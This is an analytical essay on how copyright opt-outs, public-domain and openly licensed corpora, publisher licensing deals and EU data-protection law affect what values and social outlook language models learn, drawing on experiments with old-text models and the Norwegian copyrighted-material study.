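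### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could answer the question by extending Fan and colleagues' design. They would pretrain one model on a full corpus and a second on the same corpus without the sites that have opted out, replacing their text with more from sites that have not. For a third model, they would instead remove an equal amount of text at random from sites of similar size and subject. Any difference in outlook between the second and third models would then come from which publishers opted out, not how much text was removed. They would need to train each version several times, because runs on identical data can also differ by chance.

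The choice of questions matters as much as the training. The researchers should first compare the blocked sites with the open ones and write questions about issues on which their views differ. Some questions should concern events since 2023, which old crawls don't cover, and some should concern subjects that developers rarely address in post-training. The researchers should test every model before post-training, after light post-training, and after post-training that deliberately teaches political neutrality. Repeating the experiment in a language such as Slovak or Scottish Gaelic, where each publisher supplies a larger share of the text, would also be worthwhile.

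Fan and colleagues have already trained pairs of models that differ only in whether the training data excludes publishers that opted out, so a first test would need no new training. Researchers could give each pair opposing statements about the same issue and compare the probabilities the models assign to them. A clear difference would be the first direct evidence that opt-outs change a model's views. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that they don't, because models this small handle political questions badly.

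If opt-outs changed a model's outlook before post-training but the change vanished afterwards, they would matter mainly to people who build on published weights and do their own post-training. If the change survived neutrality training, it would also reach users of the finished assistants.

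## What values does a model learn from text that is free of copyright risk?

A developer can avoid opt-outs and most of the risk of copyright lawsuits by training only on text whose copyright has expired, text written by a government, or text whose owner lets anyone reuse it. Each of these sources favours particular authors. Text whose copyright has expired was written long ago, government text comes from officials and judges, and freely reusable text often comes from academics, programmers and volunteers who don't make a living by selling their writing.

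### The argument about "low-friction" data

Levendowski (2018) argued in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* that copyright law steers developers towards biased text. Large companies can get copyrighted material safely. Facebook's users upload it under terms that let the company use it, and IBM can afford to buy it. A newcomer can do neither and risks a lawsuit if it copies without a licence, so it trains on what Levendowski calls "biased, low-friction data", which is easy to get and unlikely to cause legal trouble.

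Her main example is the email archive of Enron, a Texas energy company that collapsed during a federal fraud investigation. In 2003 a US regulator put 1.6 million emails from Enron employees online. A professor at MIT bought the raw files for $10,000 and released them in a form that software could read. The employees may still own the copyright in their emails, but hardly anyone expects them to sue, and the archive became a common training set for spam filters and other email software. Software trained on it learns how colleagues write to each other from the staff of one company with a notoriously unethical culture.

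Levendowski applies the same reasoning to old books and to Wikipedia. In 2018 most of the US public domain dated from before 1923. A system trained only on such books would learn "queer" as a word for "strange" or an insult, but not as a word that gay people have reclaimed. Wikipedia is modern and openly licensed, but a 2011 survey found that only 8.5% of its editors were women. When Levendowski wrote, Wikipedia had an article of nearly 4,000 words on the American football player Rob Gronkowski and none on Stanleyetta Titus, the first woman admitted to the New York bar. Levendowski proposes that courts treat training on protected works as fair use, so that developers can add modern text to what they already have.

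*Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), a response by the AI research company Fast Forward Labs to an early version of Levendowski's article, calls the legal argument persuasive but the benefits overstated. Recent textbooks, for example, may be no less biased than Wikipedia. Levendowski's opening example supports this objection. Word2vec, a Google tool that learns which words people use in similar ways, completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker" after learning from recent, copyrighted articles in Google News.

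Writing for an authors' group, Johnson and Liou (2024) restate the argument in *Introducing the Authors Alliance's First Zine* and concede that recent works also carry bias, as does Levendowski. Her best reply is that developers can choose which protected works to add. If they know a corpus lacks women's biographies, they can look for some, whether or not protected works are less biased on average. Michael Carroll, who reviewed Levendowski's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, also read it as a proposal to diversify training data selectively.

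This reply is strongest where a view is entirely missing from text that is free of copyright risk. A developer can repeat a rare text fifty times, but reweighting books from before 1931 will not produce an argument about fertility treatment. The reply is weaker where nobody has noticed that a view is missing, because a developer that adds protected text in bulk may add more of the views already in its data.

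Other scholars agree that training only on text free of copyright risk can bias a model, but have doubts about relying on fair use to fix this. Johnson and Liou quote the copyright scholar Matthew Sag, who expects a model limited to public domain and openly licensed text to reflect "a distinctly unrepresentative set of authors". But in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, Sag (2024) also warns against using fair use as a general tool of public policy. Johnson and Liou add that many marginalised people may prefer to keep their stories out of training data, even if including them would make the model fairer.

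The pressure that Levendowski described now falls on different developers. The largest companies copy protected text and defend the practice in court, with mixed results so far. Universities and non-profits that publish their training data face more legal risk, because publication shows owners what the corpus contains and distributes more copies. Levendowski had already noted that courts are more lenient towards copies the public never sees, which gives companies a reason to keep their data secret.

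### What the low-risk corpora contain

In the United States, most works published before 1978 stay protected for 95 years after publication, so text published before 1931 was free by January 2026. Another year of works becomes free each January, and books from 1968 will become free in 2064. Some later works are already free because their owners failed to renew the copyright or left out the copyright notice. In Europe the term usually runs from the author's death, so a 1925 novel by someone who died in 1975 is free in the United States but protected in Europe until the end of 2045.

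Common Corpus, a collection led by the French company Pleias, held about 2 trillion tokens in its 2025 version. Somewhat less than half came from out-of-copyright books and newspapers in several languages. The rest came from government and legal documents, scientific articles, code, and openly licensed web pages such as Wikipedia. The first version, from 2024, contained older material, mostly texts from the 18th and 19th centuries.

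The Common Pile, which a group of universities and non-profits released in June 2025, contains 8 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources. The sources include research papers, patents, court opinions, parliamentary debates, old books, technical question-and-answer sites and transcripts of openly licensed videos. More than half of the raw text was code. The group trained two versions of Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens of this text and the other on 2 trillion. Comma performed about as well overall as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which had trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. It was better at coding but clearly worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. That fits a corpus with many patents and few personal blogs.

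Apertus, which Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, reduces copyright risk in another way. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Much of that text is ordinary web text under copyright, but the developers removed sites that barred AI crawlers as of January 2025, even from older crawls, which is the rule that Fan and colleagues tested. They also used a training method that makes the model less likely to memorise passages. At its release, Apertus performed about as well as the best models with published training data. This is evidence of what a model can do when its developer respects opt-outs, but it is little evidence about training on free text alone. The model's answers on controversial subjects also reflect post-training, in which the developers used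 a written charter of Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus.

Modern text with low copyright risk contains plenty of moral argument, but most of it comes from people in an official or professional role. American judges disagree in their published opinions about abortion, marriage and the death penalty, and members of parliament attack each other's policies in the official record. Recent novels, memoirs, sermons and newspaper columns are scarce. A low-risk corpus could well include a health minister's speech in parliament defending the closure of village hospitals, but it would not include the newspaper column that accused her of betraying rural voters.

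### Models trained only on old text

Several researchers have trained models only on old text, mostly to study history or to test how models handle topics absent from their training data. These models also show what would happen if a developer could use only text whose copyright has expired.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training text | Where the text came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law |
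| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 97.68% from Harvard Library books |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 1918 | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | Mostly Polish periodicals, with 78.6% of the text from one library |

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained on text from before 1931, a cutoff the researchers chose because text that old is in the US public domain. They also trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a modern web dataset. Talkie did worse than the second model on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

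A model can learn to use language from old text, but it can't learn later ideas from it and may substitute older ones without any sign of doubt. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, asked the largest Polish model to complete sentences about events after 1918. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building that had collapsed and killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently treating the union as a dynastic one. Such a model might also answer questions about modern moral issues with older ideas. Asked about consent in marriage, for instance, it might well discuss the parents' consent.

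The table also shows how few institutions these models depend on. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Language Model from 1913* that their corpus centres on the United States and Britain, and that Harvard's collection leans towards American publications. In the Polish corpus, 62% of the scanned documents came from Austria-Hungary and only 23% from the Russian Empire, which included Warsaw. The public domain is much more varied, and includes Mary Wollstonecraft on the rights of women, Frederick Douglass on slavery, and a large socialist and Black press. A developer could give these texts more weight if a library had kept and scanned them.

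Bad scans probably narrow the range further. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. When Kocur tried to correct 20 passages by hand, nine were beyond repair, often because the software had mixed lines from neighbouring columns. Newspapers have more columns than books, so the popular press is likely to be affected most.

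Later values are also hard to keep out. Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the Polish training text included 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Post-training is a bigger problem. Levine and colleagues first used examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides to train talkie to converse, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Any tolerance in the finished chatbot's answers may therefore come from Claude.

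Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing an example answer to contain only words from a particular old passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". They still warn that later social values may have leaked into their model and would be hard to detect.

### How prejudiced are these models?

Of these three projects, only Kocur's measured how often a model's output was prejudiced. The prompts came from historical documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model wrote 2,577 continuations, and 320 of them (12.4%) mentioned such a group. Kocur read a random 32 of the 320 and judged three to be prejudiced.

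If those 32 were typical, about 1.2% of all the continuations were prejudiced, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be between roughly 0.4% and 3%. The count also excludes prejudice against women and any other group outside the three categories. Kocur had five modern language models classify a similar set of continuations by the same written criterion, and the highest resulting rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest. A study that relied on a single automated judge could therefore produce an estimate several times higher or lower depending on which model it used.

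The individual outputs are more striking but are weaker evidence. Kocur gave two of the Polish models the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a stock newspaper heading of the time. The model with 107 million parameters produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model wrote in the style of a population study and made up its figures. These outputs show that the models learned antisemitic language and can reproduce it when a prompt invites it, but not how often they produce it in response to other prompts. The largest model continued a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", with a birth notice.

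Levine and colleagues warn that talkie may offend its users, and Luo and colleagues say much the same of their model, but neither team reports how often this happens. Their main tests cover knowledge, language and leaks of later facts. So the best available measurement of prejudice in a model trained on old text uses 32 passages from a very small Polish model.

### Filtering and rewriting old text

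*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) explains why filters built for web pages work badly at removing prejudice from old text. The filters were trained on recent web text, which differs from old text in both language and appearance. One filter, tested on Common Corpus, gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, which are common in old print, and to passages with harmless words such as "fear" and "army". Lists of banned words do no better. In one collection of old newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a female dog or other animal. Scanning errors cause further mistakes. Discarding old text by mistake is a serious loss because there is far less of it than web text.

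Arnett and colleagues instead built Celadon, a classifier for historical text. It scores a passage from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of harm: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, as well as violence. A passage that only implies a prejudice should score 1, and one that openly promotes hatred should score 3. People first scored a handful of passages. The researchers then chose Llama 3.1 from several models to score about 2 million more, because its scores were closest to the human ones. They trained Celadon, which is smaller than Llama 3.1, on about 640,000 of those scores.

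Violence was the most common problem. In each of the other categories, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above zero. This roughly matches Kocur's low count, and both results suggest that openly hostile passages are a small part of old print. But authors also conveyed much of their outlook through what they took for granted. A household manual may assume on every page that a wife has no income of her own without expressing any hostility towards women.

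The researchers plan to keep mildly biased passages in the corpus with a content warning and have a model rewrite the worst passages in a milder form. The warnings may themselves affect the values a model learns. In an experiment by Minder and colleagues, inserted comments changed the values that models ranked highest, whereas excluding harmful documents did not. That experiment used much longer comments on modern text, so it only indirectly supports a similar effect from short warnings on old newspapers.

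Having a model rewrite a prejudiced passage introduces that model's judgement and makes the text synthetic. It also removes evidence of what people once believed. Kocur left the prejudice in the Polish corpus because historical researchers need that evidence, and recommended filtering the trained model's answers before any public use. For a general assistant, it may be best to keep the passage and add an explanation, because a model that has never read racist propaganda may be worse at recognising it.

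### Is modern open text enough?

Training only on low-risk text probably doesn't hinder a model from learning conduct values. Books from before 1931 include *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, a play about rebellious robots, but they contain almost nothing about AI systems, and Tice and colleagues' filtered model did better without text about AI. A developer can still add synthetic documents about good conduct, however old the rest of the corpus is.

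The social outlook of Comma and talkie is harder to judge, because their developers compared them with other models mainly on capability. Comma passes ordinary tests despite being trained without most protected text, but those tests don't measure attitudes toward subjects such as divorce.

Talkie and its modern twin would make a good first test because they differ mainly in their training text. Researchers could ask both the same moral questions before post-training. To find out whether adding modern open text would make Talkie's answers match its twin's, they would need a third model of the same design, trained on old books and modern open text.

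The wording of a values questionnaire would affect its results. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of HellaSwag in 19th-century prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Their 1913 model's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54%. Similarly, an old-text model might give an odd answer to a modern values questionnaire simply because it misunderstood the question. Researchers would need to ask in both styles and rely on differences that appear in both.

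Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers added text on a chosen subject. Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers about China by adding only 6,400 articles. A modest amount of modern text on women's rights or race might therefore outweigh a great deal of old text. Court opinions, parliamentary debates and Wikipedia articles discuss both subjects at length, so adding them may well be enough to outweigh the old text on issues that modern institutions have argued about in public.

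A low-risk corpus is less likely to teach a model enough about matters that people mostly discuss outside its sources. It may contain laws and statistics on care homes and medical research on dementia, but few recent accounts by people who had to decide whether to put a parent in a home. Its fullest accounts of family duty may be Victorian novels, and a model trained on it may draw on those novels when a user asks what children owe their parents.

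## Can licences bring the missing viewpoints back?

A licence can give a developer the recent memoirs, novels and newspaper columns that a low-risk corpus lacks. But it can change a model's values only if it covers training, and many of the deals AI companies announce emphasise other uses, such as retrieval (also called grounding) and display, in which a chatbot shows the user an extract or summary.

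Suppose our newspaper licenses its articles to OpenAI for retrieval and display but not for training. If a user asks why village hospitals closed, ChatGPT may find the column about the health minister and summarise it with a link. If another user asks whether a state owes every village a hospital, the model may answer without retrieving anything. The answer then depends on the model's weights, which were trained without the column.

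### Forms of licence

| Form | Who grants permission | What it covers | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deal | A publisher or platform | Whatever the contract lists | The publisher or platform, which may share the money with authors |
| Collective licence | An organisation that represents many owners | The uses its members have authorised | The members, under an agreed formula |
| Pay-per-crawl | Whoever runs the website | Fetching a page; later uses depend on the site's terms | The website's operator |
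| Statutory licence | The legislature, even if owners object | The uses named in the law | Owners, usually through an official collecting body |

Some direct deals allow training and others don't. The *New York Times* lets Amazon show extracts and train its own models, for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the trade magazine Press Gazette. *Le Monde*'s deal with Perplexity excludes training. Platforms also sell access to their users' posts. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year, according to *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list of mostly unconfirmed terms from the public relations firm Everything-PR. Reddit's posts probably include many first-hand accounts of caring for a parent, but the money goes to Reddit, not to the people who wrote them.

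Collective licences spare developers from negotiating with thousands of owners. In 2026 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reported that the non-profit RSL Collective had about 1,500 media members and a blanket licence that was not yet active. In Denmark a single organisation, DPCMO, negotiates for almost the entire news industry. It had no deal with OpenAI and sued it in February 2026. The News/Media Alliance, a US trade body, has an opt-in deal with the AI company Bria that gives publishers half the revenue, but it covers retrieval for business customers. In 2025 the UK's Copyright Licensing Agency announced plans for a collective licence that would cover training and pay both authors and publishers.

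Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, began testing pay-per-crawl in 2025. A site's owner sets a price, and Cloudflare withholds the page from a crawler that doesn't agree to pay it. Paying gets the developer a copy of the page, but doesn't by itself settle whether the developer may train on the text or whether the site's owner had the right to allow that.

A statutory licence would do most to keep the mix of viewpoints intact, because no owner could withdraw their work. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed such a licence for AI training, with developers paying royalties to owners. An industry source told Storyboard18 in January 2026 that Indian policy was moving in this direction. But a statutory licence would also override the wishes of people who have good reasons to keep their writing out.

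### Which publishers have deals?

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* counts about 280 licensing deals between copyright owners and AI companies as of April 2026, including deals for images and video. In news, the buyers started with large national publishers. According to Blick's *Les médias de LVMH signent un accord avec OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI announced an agreement on 16 November 2026 with the media division of the French luxury group LVMH, whose titles include *Les Echos*, *Le Parisien* and *Paris Match*. Two days later OpenAI announced another with the publisher of *Le Figaro*. That announcement promises summaries and excerpts in ChatGPT, with links, from both current and archived articles, but doesn't mention training.

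A contract may allow training even if its announcement doesn't mention it, and the trade press disagrees about what deals usually cover. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* describes the 2025 agreements as typically allowing training, often on articles behind a paywall. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), from the newsletter Media and the Machine, describes a shift from training data to live access, and counts 2 live-access deals in 2023 and 18 in 2025. Most contracts are confidential, so nobody outside the companies knows how much licensed news goes into pretraining.

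Google has the widest programme, with 400 publications in its News AI pilot (Google, *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot*, 2026). MediaPost's *Google Finds Links To Expand News Pilot Beyond 400 Publications* (2026) reports that Google pays them for the delivery and use of their content to develop AI features. This use may or may not include training. Press Gazette noted that the pilot's first deals, in December 2025, were not licensing deals.

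Small publishers are mostly missing from the licensing market. In June 2026 the trade association Digital Content Next described local newspapers, ethnic and indigenous media and publishers in languages other than English as largely absent from it. The main exceptions belong to a chain or a trade body. USA Today Co., for example, brought more than 200 local titles into its deal with Perplexity. Village Media, a Canadian local news company, made its own agreement with OpenAI in September 2026, in return for funding, technical support and credits to use OpenAI's models. The market may be opening up, at least in Britain, where a report summarised in Copyright Agency's *New UK report shows how publishers are licensing for AI* (2026) forecast that the number of publishers active in the market would almost double in 2026.

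OpenAI's partners publish in English, French, Spanish, German, Portuguese, Norwegian and Swedish, among other languages. A consultant told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. But it now has at least three in France, and in September 2026 it signed two newspaper groups in India for a reported $5 million and $3 million a year. Everything-PR's list has no African publishers, although Google's pilot may include some.

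None of these lists includes ratings of the publishers' politics, so they can't show whether licences offset the loss of centrist news sites, which block AI crawlers most often.

### The Norwegian experiment

The best evidence on what protected text adds to a model comes from Norway. In late 2023, Norwegian publishers' organisations asked the government for compensation if developers trained models on their works. The Ministry of Culture told the National Library to measure how much difference the works made to models. The copyright owners' organisations agreed to the experiment. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country.

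De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. Their base corpus had 40.1 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, government reports, computer code, and books and newspapers they were already free to use. The extended corpus, which added protected books and newspapers, had 82.1 billion words. Only about 27 billion of the extra 42 billion words were protected text. Most of the rest was foreign-language text and code, which the researchers added to keep the proportions between languages the same.

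They trained one model with 7 billion parameters on each corpus, for the same number of steps, and tested both on 28 tasks such as summarising, translating and answering factual questions. The model trained on the extended corpus scored 6.73% higher overall. To compare kinds of text, the researchers then gave the base model further training on one selection of protected works at a time:

| Further training on | Words available | Change from the base model |
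|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

The comparison was with the original base model rather than one given the same amount of further training on ordinary text, so some of the gains may come from the extra training itself. The result for fiction also depends on the choice of tasks. Novels made the model's writing more varied, but no task tested storytelling or understanding of plot.

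Protected text mattered much less when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained on a large amount of mostly English text. The extended corpus then raised the total score by only about 0.6%. Post-training on nearly 5,000 Norwegian instructions also narrowed the gap between the two models trained from scratch, from 6.7% to about 3%.

None of the 28 tasks required a moral or political judgement. The closest was a combined score for fairness and truthfulness, which measured prejudice against groups and the repetition of common misconceptions. Adding protected text lowered this score from 53.5 to 51.0 in the models trained from scratch and raised it from 51.3 to 54.6 in those that started from Mistral. Both differences reversed when the researchers ranked the models on each measure separately. The experiment is good evidence that Norwegian newspapers can improve a model's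 Norwegian, but it doesn't show whether they change the model's answers about topics such as wind farms on Sámi grazing land.

Permission can also be challenged after a model is trained. After seeing the results, some owners disputed what an older agreement allowed developers to do with about a billion words of newspapers in the base corpus. De la Rosa and colleagues could not release their original models, so they trained new ones without those newspapers. The new models performed about as well.

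### National models and community licences

A government that wants a model in its own language can negotiate for a whole country's press at once. The Dutch research organisation TNO and two partners did this for their model, GPT-NL. In 2025 Dutch news publishers agreed to supply their archives for training in return for a share of the model's licence income. This is probably the most direct way to bring a small country's recent journalism into pretraining. But it helps only people who use the national model, unless the publishers also license their archives to larger developers.

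Some communities set conditions on who may use their language and for what. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of Māori speakers to build speech recognition. It turned down a foreign company that offered to pay for such recordings by the hour. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship, treats the broadcaster as the data's guardian rather than its owner. Anyone who wants the data must ask permission, and the benefits must go to the people it came from.

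African researchers have written licences with a similar aim. The Nwulite Obodo licence, which came out of the University of Pretoria in 2025, requires users in rich countries to share the benefits and gives users in developing countries easier terms. The Esethu licence, first applied to recordings in isiXhosa, a South African language, is meant to return income to the community and pay for more data.

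These licences fit a speech recogniser or a translation tool better than a general assistant. A developer that mixes a Māori archive into trillions of tokens can't easily show that the model benefits Māori, and once it publishes the weights it can't control who uses them. Much of the material is also recorded speech, which would need transcribing before a language model could train on it. The community's views will therefore probably shape the models it controls but not the large commercial ones, and the community may prefer this outcome.

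### Would licensing widen the range of views?

Karen Rønde, who runs the Danish publishers' organisation, told the Reuters Institute that her organisation's campaign is about "cultural and linguistic diversity" as well as payment. The argument is reasonable, and a licensed archive doesn't have to be huge to affect a model's answers. Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers about China with 6,400 articles, about as many as a regional newspaper might publish in a year. If a licence covered training, a few such newspapers could plausibly change what a model says about village hospitals.

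Mattioli (2024), in *Facilitative Fair Use*, expects the opposite effect if developers may train only on licensed and public domain works. Developers would have to find and negotiate with the owners of perhaps hundreds of millions of works, and some owners would refuse, so even the largest companies would end up with far fewer works. Those works would carry over the biases of publishing, where the major houses have favoured white authors. This is a strong argument against making licences the only route to protected text. It is weaker where a developer uses licences to add to what it can already copy lawfully.

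The selection problem also remains in that case, because developers choose whom to pay. Weinberg (2024) notes that most of the companies making deals have a lot of cultural power but a relatively small share of all works. A developer could therefore satisfy its loudest critics without adding much text. *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, a report by Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya of the Open Markets Institute, warns that the market is repeating the mistakes of the search and social media era. A Brookings article on the same research calls direct deals "structurally inaccessible" to most publishers. Payment by use, which is becoming more common, also favours outlets whose articles chatbots already retrieve often.

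Licensing works best for small collections. Mahari and Longpre (2024) note in *Discit ergo est* that critics consider it unrealistic for pretraining because a corpus has so many authors, but they themselves think it much more feasible for smaller datasets written specially for later training. Such datasets are well suited to teaching conduct values. For social outlook, licences are most likely to restore text from large newsrooms that have opted out, and least likely to restore text from small publishers when negotiating for it would cost more than a developer expects it to be worth.

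### Does the publisher own what it sells?

A publisher can license only the rights it holds. Staff journalists' employers usually own their articles, and academics often transfer copyright to the journal, so the publisher can sell training rights without asking the writers. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists a deal of about $10 million for the academic publisher Taylor & Francis. When the deal became public in 2024, some of the publisher's authors complained that nobody had asked them or let them opt out. An author's work may therefore end up in the corpus even if the author objects to AI. *Le Monde* does share its AI revenue, giving 25% to its journalists.

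Freelancers and novelists often keep more of their rights, especially under contracts that predate AI. In 2001, the US Supreme Court ruled on a similar gap in publishers' rights, holding that the *New York Times* and other publishers had needed freelancers' permission to put their articles into electronic databases. The newspaper then removed tens of thousands of freelance articles. A cautious publisher might do the same before giving its archive to a developer, leaving only the staff's opinions.

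Asking each author avoids that problem, but the selection then depends on who agrees. In 2024 the book publisher HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors $2,500 per title for a three-year training licence and let each one decide. Authors who distrust AI companies are the most likely to refuse, so the licensed books may under-represent their views on technology, and perhaps on work and big business too.

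## How does data protection law restrict text in which people express their values?

A developer that licenses an article from its publisher may still have legal duties to the living people the article describes. In the EU, the GDPR sets general duties for all personal data, and Article 9 bans processing special-category data unless an exception applies. This includes data that reveals political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation. People often reveal these things when they explain what they value, so the strictest rules cover some of the text most likely to shape a model's social outlook.

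### Duties to the people in a corpus

Training a model outside the EU is a less reliable way to avoid the GDPR than to avoid European copyright law. The GDPR can cover a company's processing outside the EU if it is connected to the work of an EU office, and it can also cover companies that have no EU office but offer services to people in the EU.

A developer that scrapes the column about the health minister needs a lawful basis. It can't ask everyone named in a web crawl for consent, so in practice it relies on legitimate interest. It must also state its purpose in advance. The EDPB expects regulators to ask for some detail about that purpose, such as the type of model, what it should be able to do, and whether the developer intends to sell it.

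Data minimisation, the duty to use only the data that this purpose requires, leaves some room for value-shaping. The Board accepts that a developer may need personal data to avoid bias, if it names that aim specifically and can't achieve it with other data, such as anonymised text. A developer whose corpus is full of writing by city journalists could argue that it needs posts by rural voters, but it would have to show that they are underrepresented.

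The developer must also tell people that it is using their data. A company that scrapes websites has no contact details for most of the people whose data it collects. The GDPR doesn't require individual notice where it would take disproportionate effort, but the Board says developers may rely on this exception only when they fully meet its conditions. Anyone who finds out can object on grounds relating to their own situation. The developer must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons that override their rights.

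### The legitimate interest test

Opinion 28/2024 asks regulators to check three conditions, and a developer must meet all of them.

A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The Board gives developing a conversational assistant as an example. In a footnote, it lists the EU copyright directive among the laws that may affect whether an interest is lawful. A developer that ignores a valid copyright opt-out might therefore also lose its legal basis for using the personal data.

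The processing must be **necessary**, which means that it serves the interest and that no less intrusive method that works just as well is reasonably available. If the developer could reach its goal with a model that involves no personal data, the processing is unnecessary. As with fair use, this requirement makes it harder to justify using strangers' posts to teach conduct values than to broaden a model's social outlook.

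**Balance.** The regulator weighs the developer's interest against the rights of the people whose data is used. It considers how private the data is, how much the developer collects, what harm could follow, and whether people could reasonably have expected this use. Safeguards such as masking names can shift the outcome in the developer's favor. The Board warns that indiscriminate scraping may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves.

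The opinion does not settle whether any particular company passes. National regulators decide that case by case, so two developers with similar corpora may get different decisions.

### When is a model anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Some developers argue that a trained model is anonymous because it contains only statistical patterns, but the EDPB rejects this as a general rule. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract data about that person directly from the model or obtain it by asking the model questions, even by accident.

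The regulator considers who has access to the model, so published weights may need tougher testing than a model only employees can use. The developer has to document its tests. If the regulator can't confirm the claim from that evidence, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

A general assistant will struggle to pass the test, because users expect it to answer questions about living politicians. But the test doesn't cover attitudes, just as copyright law's rules on memorised copies don't. If a small model has learned to disapprove of hospital closures from thousands of complaints but can't reveal anything about the people who complained, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model. The law affects such a model's values only by restricting its training text.

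### The ban on data that reveals beliefs

A developer that passes the legitimate interest test still needs a separate exception for special-category data. The most useful exception for a web crawl covers data that the person it describes has "manifestly made public".

The EU's Court of Justice reads this exception narrowly. It asks whether the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. According to a 2024 report by the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, public access alone does not prove this intent. Someone else may have posted the information, or the person may have misunderstood a privacy setting.

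The Court also reads "revealing" broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that a spouse's name can count as special-category data because readers can infer sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, a post about fasting during Ramadan may reveal the author's religion without naming it. It is less clear which moral convictions count as philosophical beliefs. Pacifism probably does, but the opinion that adult children should visit their parents more often may not.

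A further ruling is the biggest problem for web crawls. Under it, if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, the ban covers the whole set if even one sensitive item lacks an exception. Read literally, this would forbid almost any large web crawl.

### One forum post

In 2016 a woman posts on an open village forum under the username she also uses on Instagram. She writes that, as a practising Catholic and a member of the governing party, she considers the closure of the local hospital a sin against old people. She adds that her neighbour Pavel, the union steward at the dairy, has a bad heart and now lives an hour from a cardiologist.

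The username doesn't make the post anonymous, because anyone can look up the username on Instagram. Her religion and party membership are special-category data. She chose to state them on a page that anyone could read, so the exception for data a person has manifestly made public probably applies. The argument for applying it would be much weaker if only registered villagers could read the forum when she posted and a software change later made it public.

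Pavel's union role and heart condition are also special-category data. The exception for "manifestly public" data doesn't cover them, because he posted neither and she can't make them public on his behalf. If he had spoken about the union on television, the exception might cover his role but not his heart condition.

The developer could delete the sentence about Pavel and mask the username. The moral argument would remain, including her reasons as a Catholic and a party member. But masking doesn't guarantee anonymity, since anyone who pastes an unusual sentence into a search engine may find the original post.

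The developer then has to balance its interest against hers. She wrote for her neighbours ten years ago and could hardly have expected a language model to learn from it. But the page was public, one post has a tiny effect, and the developer has removed her name, so a regulator could reasonably side with the developer. It would probably be less sympathetic if the developer had kept the username or built a model to describe the politics of named villagers.

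### Meta's public posts

The main European ruling on such text concerns Meta. In 2024, the company planned to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, but paused after Ireland's Data Protection Commission intervened. Meta then worked with the Irish regulator and added a right to object and technical measures to remove identifying details, according to Freshfields (2025), a law firm that approves of the eventual ruling. Meta announced that training would start on 27 May 2025. Users who wanted to keep all their posts out had to object by 26 May, according to another law firm, Loschelder (2025).

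The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction. It argued that Meta had not shown that the training was necessary and proportionate. The court refused on 23 May 2025, finding that Meta could rely on legitimate interest.

According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges held that users who reveal special-category data such as their beliefs in a public profile or post have made it public, because an average user must know that anyone can read it and that search engines may find it. For sensitive facts about other people, the judges assumed that the ban takes effect only once the person asks Meta to remove them. On that view, Meta could train on the forum post's remark about Pavel until he asked for its removal. The court was not entirely sure of this point. It is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of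 the ban, since Pavel may never learn that the post exists.

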